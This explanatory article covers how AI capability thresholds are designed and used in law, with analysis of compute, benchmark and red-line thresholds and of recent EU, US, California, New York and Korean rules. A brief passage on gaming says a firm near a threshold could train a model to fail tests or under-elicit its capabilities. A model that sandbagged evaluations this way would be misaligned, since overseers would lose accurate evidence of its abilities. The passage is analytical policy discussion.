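# Statistical soundness and legibility in AI capability thresholds

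## What is a capability threshold, and what makes one sound or legible?

A capability threshold is a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and attaches legal or practical consequences to crossing it. Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence need such rules because they usually want to scrutinise a small number of highly capable models and leave the rest alone. The highly capable models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. Regulators cannot measure a model's capability directly, so they have to measure something else in its place. Measures that follow capability closely tend to be hard to explain and check, while simple ones tend to follow it loosely or become outdated quickly.

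Statistical soundness and legibility are in tension in capability thresholds. Statistical soundness is how well a measure captures what it should, with known error and comparable results across models. Legibility is how easily regulators, firms, courts and the public can understand, predict, check and contest the measure.

### A quantity, a value and a consequence

In September 2024 the governor of California asked a group of academics for advice on governing AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity of interest, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a set value, such as 10^26 operations, and applies heavier scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. Thresholds are also common outside AI. For example, the Fair Labor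 Standards Act exempts American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its record-keeping duties.

Bommasani and colleagues have two reservations about thresholds. The first is that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so the law will treat a model 1% under the line differently from a model 1% over it, even though the two may behave identically. The second is that the measured quantity is a proxy for something regulators cannot measure directly.

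A proxy can be several steps removed from what it is meant to measure. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the number of operations used in training correlates with a model's error at predicting text, that error correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If every link were linear with a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, and the errors at each link were independent, the correlation between training operations and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Training operations would then account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk.

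The California Report on Frontier AI Policy sorts the quantities a threshold could use into four families: properties of the developer (number of employees), the cost (training operations, money), the model (test results) and its impact (number of users). By default, it recommends choosing the family that matches the rule's purpose. It cautions against the usual measures of company size because some leading AI developers have relatively few employees, while a huge firm in another industry would fall under the rule even if it were only trying AI out.

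### Filters and limits

Some thresholds are filters, used only to select models or firms for closer scrutiny. Others are limits, which a developer may not cross until it has met stated conditions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the capability thresholds in company safety policies as limits, since a risky activity may go ahead only if the model's capabilities fall below the threshold or adequate safety measures are in place. The same quantity can serve either purpose. The number of operations used in training usually serves as a filter, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes it as the trigger for a pause in development, which would make it a limit.

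Whether a threshold is a filter or a limit determines how much error a regulator can tolerate. A false positive is a harmless model that the threshold catches, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it misses. Suppose 10 of 100 models could really help someone mount a serious cyberattack. A threshold based on training operations catches 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, which leaves 22 false positives and 2 false negatives. If the threshold is a filter, the 22 harmless models go through a round of testing and then go on sale. If it is a limit, their developers must build unnecessary safeguards before they can sell them. Raising the threshold until it catches only 12 models, 6 of them dangerous, would reduce false positives from 22 to 6 but increase false negatives from 2 to 4.

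When a threshold serves as a filter, a lower one is usually better, because later testing will clear the false alarms but never sees the models that the filter missed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, a threshold based on the number of training operations may miss small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large benign ones.

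*Training Compute Thresholds* concludes from this that crude proxies should be paired with cheap, provisional requirements, and better proxies with costly, definitive ones. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) likewise recommend that safety testing in the European Union reserve expensive tests for models that have already crossed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses. People will still disagree about whether false positives or false negatives are worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would help with false positives but not false negatives.

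### Four things to draw a line on

Training compute is the number of floating-point (arithmetic) operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and a composite score is one number computed from results on several benchmarks. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines four benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and sets its illustrative threshold at the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

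A pass rate is the share of test tasks that a model completes. The same proposal sets a pass-rate threshold of 65% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. A model that scores below this threshold would need no further testing.

A red line is a capability, described in words, that a model must not have, or must not have without stated safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from OpenAI's April 2025 policy. It concerns a model that can, without human help, "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

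A model's training compute depends on which stages of training the rule counts. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model over vast amounts of text so that it predicts the next word better; the average error that remains is the pretraining loss. Post-training covers all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that led to good results. In 2024 *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. But it also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering have both grown in relative importance since then. None of the regimes that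 *Beyond Training* (2026) compares bases a duty on the compute used while answering.

### What soundness consists of

Validity comes first, because even an exact measure of the wrong thing is useless. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) treats the abilities of AI models as psychologists have long treated personality, as something nobody can observe directly. Policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and a benchmark score is only evidence of that ability. The evidence is often weak. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Of the articles introducing them, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One example in the paper is AIME, a mathematics exam that people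 sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, so a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

A valid measure can still be imprecise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The difference matters when a score is near a cutoff. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. If the 50 tasks were a random draw and a model solved 60% of them, the 95% range for its success rate on similar tasks would be about 46% to 74%. With the same score on all 500 tasks, the range would be about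 56% to 64%. A 65% cutoff lies inside the first range and just outside the second. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

When a model carries out tasks, its score depends partly on its harness, or scaffold, the software that supplies it with files, runs its commands and decides when to stop. This makes models hard to compare. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. If a legal cutoff were set at 50%, the model would fall below it in the first harness and above it in the second. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), changing only the scaffold can change which models appear best on some benchmarks.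 It recommends that evaluators use several scaffolds when rating the model itself, but says they can treat the scaffold as part of what they are measuring when rating a product as people will use it.

The last component is resistance to gaming. Gaming a threshold means changing the measured value without changing the capability or risk it stands for. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. AI companies ordinarily want high scores, and Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A company close to a legal threshold has a reason to want a low score instead. It could train a model to fail the relevant test, or run the test without drawing out what the model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues hope that the embarrassment of a poor score will deter this, and would let the regulator's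 own result prevail if it were substantially higher using the same methods. Training compute is harder to game, because with the same methods less compute generally yields a less capable model.

Test questions can also leak into training data by accident and inflate a model's score. To prevent this, NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 with datasets that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The secrecy also means that a developer who doubts a result cannot rerun the test.

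### Five checks of legibility

A threshold is more legible when a non-specialist can say what its measure means. "The model answered 65% of the exam questions" is easier to understand than the European proposal's threshold of 0.99 on a composite measure, a value that the proposal says has no special meaning. The proposal also offers a version that runs from 0 to 1, which it calls "simpler to understand to a large audience" and says may lose very little accuracy. If that is right, some illegibility can be avoided with almost no loss of accuracy.

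A firm also needs to predict whether its model will cross the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call this determination time. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins because they budget for it, but test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. It is hard to require a firm to handle training data in a certain way if it learns only after release that the rule covers it.

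Legibility also depends on whether an outsider can recompute the value. The California report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance". Data centre operators can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Company red lines are much harder for outsiders to check because, as Anterola and colleagues found, they often depend on internal, proprietary tests.

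Court review requires more than recomputation, because a judge has to decide whether a firm crossed the line using evidence that both sides can examine. A threshold's wording can make that very difficult. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025, for example, depends on "sufficient uplift" and harm "at severe scale". According to Anterola and colleagues, the same capability could meet OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. Such policies contain few numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with one quantitative capability threshold but faults the company for not indicating how it would measure it. If a threshold has a number but no agreed measurement procedure, the two sides would dispute the procedure instead.

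The remaining check is whether the measure will mean the same thing next year. A fixed threshold can come to represent a different level of capability, as when better algorithms produce more capable models with the same 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can change the measure to keep it current, but this makes results harder to compare over time; the composite proposal calls for new tests and thresholds every six months. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk and that regulators adjust over time.

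These checks matter to different people. A regulator wants a measure that is easy to apply to many models, and a firm wants early warning. Courts need a record they can examine, and the public needs to know what crossing a threshold means. The same design choice can help some of them and hurt others. Keeping test questions secret, for example, helps a regulator trust a score but makes it harder for a firm to predict one. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, thresholds on compute, revenue and spending are popular because imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and communicate, and more predictable for companies. Researchers disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to use them. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that some defend compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only in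 combination with closer proxies.

The table turns the components of soundness and the checks of legibility into questions for each kind of threshold.

| Check | Training compute | Composite score | Pass rate | Red line in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does more compute still bring more capability? | Does one number track dangerous skills as well as general ones? | Do the tasks resemble real work? | Do the tests cover what the words describe? |
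| Precision | How far off can a firm's count be? | How wide is the error around the score? | Are there enough tasks to tell a pass from a near miss? | How often would two expert panels disagree? |
| Comparability | Do all firms count the same stages of training? | Did every model take the same tests in the same way? | Did every model run in the same harness? | Do two companies mean the same thing by similar words? |
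| Resistance to gaming | Can a firm move work to stages outside the count? | Can failing one test pull the total under the line? | Can a firm train a model to fail? | Can a firm choose tests that miss the capability? |
| Plain meaning | Can a layperson connect an operation count with danger? | Can anyone outside the field say what 0.99 means? | Does "65%" suggest more than the test shows? | Do lay and expert readers picture the same capability? |
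| Prediction by the firm | Does the training plan settle the answer in advance? | Can a firm forecast the score from smaller models? | Can a firm run the test itself beforehand? | Can a firm foresee which capabilities will appear? |
| Recomputation by outsiders | Can data-centre records confirm the count? | Are the scores and weights public? | Are the tasks public or secret? | Can an outsider repeat the company's tests? |
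| Review by a court | Is there an agreed accounting rule? | Can a judge examine the choice of tests and weights? | Can the parties rerun disputed tasks? | What evidence would prove a crossing? |
| Same meaning next year | What will the same compute buy by then? | Does the score survive a change of tests? | How soon will every new model pass? | Will experts still read the words the same way? |

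## Which thresholds do laws use today, and why did lawmakers choose simple ones?

As of December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and South Korea have laws that single out advanced AI models by their training compute. The EU sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and the others set it at 10^26. California and New York add a criterion based on the developer's revenue. Since June 2026, US federal policy has instead been to select models using classified tests, and the government has not published the result that triggers a review.

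### A rebuttable presumption in the European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. It also qualifies if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the legal test is about capability and becomes more demanding as the best models improve.

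Article 51 treats compute as evidence of capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, counting pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The Commission therefore does not have to show that a model above the threshold is unusually capable. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

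Designation covers capable models that fall below the compute threshold. If a company trains a model with only 4 × 10^24 FLOP and it turns out to be as good as its largest rivals, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

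The threshold is enough to classify most models, but companies can rebut the classification of a model that was wrongly included, and the Commission can designate one that was wrongly left out. Both corrections depend on the Commission's judgment, so a company with a model near the threshold can't be sure from the number alone whether the rules will apply.

Recital 111 of the Act calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that regulators should adjust over time and that "should be supplemented with benchmarks and indicators for model capability". The composite score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed is meant to do the latter. Article 51 lets the Commission make both changes by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

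The Commission has not used this power to change the figure. When the Act passed in 2024, the threshold covered the largest models of the day, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. Article 51 still had its 2024 wording in November 2026. A regulation amended the Act in July 2026, but none of the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to that regulation, concerns Article 51. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. By then, AI had advanced for two years since the threshold was set.

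### Compute and revenue in the United States

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because specialised models can become dangerous with far less compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

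No known model had passed 10^26 operations when *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* was written. The American order was meant to cover the next generation of models, whereas the EU wanted to cover the best existing ones, which explains much of the tenfold gap between the two thresholds.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), adopted in September 2025, keeps the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than that number of operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report covering matters such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier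 Model Disclosure Law* (2025). "Large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report the assessments they make under it.

The compute test partly addresses the California Report's warning about measures of company size, because it excludes huge firms that only use AI. But a laboratory with an extremely capable model and few customers avoids the heavier duties. Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In California it must publish a transparency report but no risk framework, while the EU presumes that its model poses systemic risk. A company with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has the same duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

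New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required training compute to have cost more than $100 million, in addition to meeting the 10^26-operation threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026. The amended Act uses California's compute and $500 million revenue thresholds. It doesn't cover companies that only build on other developers' models. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

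South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a government decree, which starts from 10^26 operations. The Act requires developers of covered models to assess risks and monitor safety incidents.

The federal government returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order concerns "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement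 and creates no right enforceable in court.

| Law | Quantity | Value | Consequence | Updating procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to test models and reduce risks | The Commission adopts a delegated act |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Reports to the federal government | The Commerce Department could redefine the conditions |
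| California SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Transparency reports; a published risk framework for large developers | A state department makes recommendations each year, and the legislature decides |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Transparency reports; published safety protocols for large developers | The legislature amends the Act |
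| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training compute | 10^26 operations | Risk assessment and incident monitoring | The government amends its decree |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Results of classified cyber tests | Unpublished | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | The NSA Director decides, after consulting other officials |

### The legal case for a fixed number

Companies need to know what a law requires before they act. They can tell from their compute budget, before training, whether they will cross a compute threshold. This matters especially in California, where SB 53 applies as soon as training starts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that compute is objective and that every developer needs it.

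A compute threshold is also easy to administer. The same article counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time of writing, so lawmakers can roughly set a regulator's workload by choosing how high to set the threshold. Because training at the top of the range costs many millions of dollars, universities and small companies fall outside the law without having to apply for an exemption.

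The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used as safety components in products, show how slow it can be to rely on detailed technical standards. Companies were meant to use these standards to demonstrate compliance, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Legislators then postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months. The 10^25 presumption needed no technical standard to identify a model, and the chapter containing it has applied since August 2025. This comparison makes the compute threshold look slightly better than it should, since the high-risk rules cover many more kinds of product. The duties for models above the compute threshold also need technical detail.

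A simple numerical threshold also helps officials treat companies equally. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, an official would have to miscount to apply it to a company the government dislikes and spare a favoured company that also exceeds it. A court can check the official's decision without judging how dangerous the model is. It has to decide only how many operations the developer used and which of them the law counts. The European presumption leaves the harder question of danger to a separate stage, where the provider brings the evidence.

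Legal principle was only part of the reason. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the bill's sponsors made several changes intended to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, and struck out the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation, so only the legislature can now change the number. New York then adopted California's tests, largely so that the two laws would match. A simple number is easy to negotiate and copy, regardless of how well it tracks capability.

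### Rules and standards

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, offers a general theory of this choice. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as "do not drive above 90 kilometres per hour", before people act. Under a standard, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed", a court or official decides much of the content afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, because someone has to find the right answer in advance, while standards take more work to use, because drivers, their lawyers and the courts have to find it again in each case.

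It follows that rules suit situations that recur often. Let *R* be the extra cost of writing a rule, *s* the cost of applying a standard to one case and *r* the cost of applying the rule to one case. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper if

*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *R*.

Suppose that writing a good capability rule takes 1,000 more days of expert work than writing a standard, but officials and companies then spend 5 days on each model under the rule and 55 under the standard. The rule saves 50 days per model, so it makes up for the extra writing time after 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 models. With 200 models it saves 9,000 days overall, and with 10 it takes 500 more days than the standard. If progress in AI forces lawmakers to rewrite the rule every year, there must be 20 models a year to make up for the extra work.

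By these criteria, frontier AI looks like a poor candidate for a rule, because few companies train models at this scale, the models differ from one another, and the technology changes quickly. Lawmakers still chose rules, partly because this one was easy to write. They could take estimates of the compute used to train existing models and set the threshold at that level or somewhat above it, without doing the harder work of finding out which models are dangerous. Skipping that work leads to errors later, and the size of those errors depends on how well compute predicts capability.

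Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are simpler than standards. A tax formula with forty terms is a rule, while "take reasonable care" is a standard. A composite benchmark score with published tests and weights would be a complex rule. Companies would know its content in advance, although they would find their result harder to forecast than an operation count. The arguments from equal treatment and judicial review would apply to it nearly as well, because they support publishing a definite test and are not by themselves reasons to choose compute.

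### What a standard does better

A standard can cover cases its drafters did not foresee. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its usual goal so that it searched for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. The candidates included known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. A duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse could cover a small specialised program like this, which a threshold of 10^26 operations would never catch.

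It is also harder to stay just below a standard, because it has no exact figure. Some standards also stay current without amendment. "The most advanced models" will refer to different models next year, while a threshold of 10^25 would have to be amended to keep up.

Laws can use standards and numbers together. In negligence cases, American courts ask whether a defendant took reasonable care and whether the harm was foreseeable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a judge could treat training compute as one piece of evidence, since greater harm is more foreseeable from a model trained with more compute. The EU AI Act similarly uses a standard as its underlying test and a number as a shortcut that either side can contest.

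Companies learn later under a standard than under a rule whether they have met it, and officials may apply it less evenly. To limit these problems, legal systems usually require officials to publish the standard, give reasons for each decision and allow an appeal.

### American federal practice in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government made decisions about particular models without a published number or standard. In April Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On 12 June, ten days after Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both for nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. OpenAI released the model broadly after the administration gave its approval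 in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Officials completed the voluntary framework around 1 August and kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen explained for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything, citing possible "grave damage to national security". The Information reported the refusal in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. One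 is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and 28 others identify the partners that AI companies could give early access.

Many of the complaints are about problems that a published number is supposed to prevent. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, published in October on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to the framework itself. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that case-by-case interventions without clear rules had created major uncertainty for the industry. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that universities, health systems and banks that build on frontier models discovered that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier without warning.

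Critics also doubted that companies were getting equal treatment. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which made it hard to tell a security decision from a reprisal. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but worries that nobody outside can check. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It wants Congress to guarantee judicial review. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise concluded that the voluntary programme was in practice an involuntary licensing regime.

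These events are weaker evidence about the framework than they appear. The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, and both the Anthropic shutdown and the limited release of GPT-5.6 began before the framework was complete. A compute threshold would not have settled the matter either, because the government wanted to know whether particular models could help people break into computer systems, and an operation count doesn't measure that. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a senior fellow called the definition of a covered model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. Officials could answer most of the complaints by publishing a standard in words, giving reasons and allowing appeals.

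Secrecy has a purpose, because a full description of the cyber tests could help a developer train a model to get around them or show an attacker what to look for. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the categories of capability and the standard of evidence should be public. There is a precedent in export-control rules, which for decades have included public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption keys, so that companies could work out their own obligations while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. Executive Order 14409 instead lets a developer ask officials privately whether its model is covered, which gives the developer some notice but gives its customers and competitors none.

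## How well does training compute stand in for capability?

Training compute predicts general capability well among models built with similar methods at about the same time. It is a much weaker predictor when models come from different years or use different training methods, and for any single dangerous skill. Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but argue that a rough measure is good enough for choosing which models to test.

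### The case for compute as a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds* makes the standard case for using training compute as a proxy for capability. It relies on the two correlations described earlier. Compute correlates with prediction error, a relationship researchers call a scaling law, and prediction error correlates with capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the link to capability more directly. The authors work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, and then modelled capability as

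*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168, so a tenfold increase adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds is therefore worth a little over a third of the distance between those two models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also found a regular relationship within two model families, using a different measure of capability: how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete.

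Heim and Koessler's other arguments are practical. A developer that knows its compute in advance can tighten security against theft before training starts. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the hardware for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. This protection weakens over time, because the compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.1 years. At that rate, after 4.2 years a $70 million training run would cost about $17.5 million.

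Compute also appeals as a measure because outsiders can check it more easily than capability. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable today, but notes that they cover one provider at a time and miss developers' own data centres. He also found that the EU, US and UK had all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

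Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a filter, and call it "a very crude proxy for risk". They would let a developer drop any precaution it took because of compute alone if testing showed it was unnecessary. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that without a first filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk, and that many start-ups could not afford them.

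### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, points out that cleaner data, better model designs and techniques applied after pretraining can all raise capability without a matching rise in compute. On some tasks, more compute has made models worse. The primer also lists small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

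This example is weaker than it looks, because a model's size is different from its training compute. A common approximation of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training data. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta used about 15 trillion for the small Llama, which gives 7.2 × 10^23. Llama is about 1/22 the size of Falcon but used about a fifth of the compute. A compute cutoff set between the two would still catch Falcon, the weaker model, and miss Llama, the stronger one.

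Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for, because the laws use them mainly as filters. They add that any weakening of the link between compute and risk is likely to be gradual. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but not to the concern that dangerous models can fall below them.

Compute is also unreliable for predicting performance on individual tasks, though it can predict performance across many tasks taken together. Alexander Erben, Heim and two co-authors reach this conclusion in a 2025 report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. In one case they cite, researchers raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68% with extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. This matters because regulators are mostly worried about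 particular skills, such as hacking, and two models with the same compute could differ greatly in those skills.

### Compute as a cost

The policy writer Dean Ball raised a different objection in April 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute is an expense, so AI companies try to get the same results with less of it even when no law applies, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. American law also regulates banks partly by size, but banks generally want to grow.

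Ball thought regulators had two poor choices. They could keep raising the threshold to cover only the largest companies, but smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Or they could leave it unchanged, and cheaper hardware would gradually bring much of the industry under the rules.

Erben and colleagues answer that leading companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to cut compute. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Heim and Koessler add that better algorithms are a form of general progress rather than a way to game the threshold.

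These replies work for most of the largest models of that period, but not for models from companies with little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and many companies that release open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) have similarly little compute. Yet Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average in the first part of that year.

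Leading companies don't always put the compute they save into larger training runs either. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still clearly better, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. A training-compute cutoff between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to increase its compute again for GPT-6, so the drop may have been temporary.

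### How fast a fixed cutoff ages

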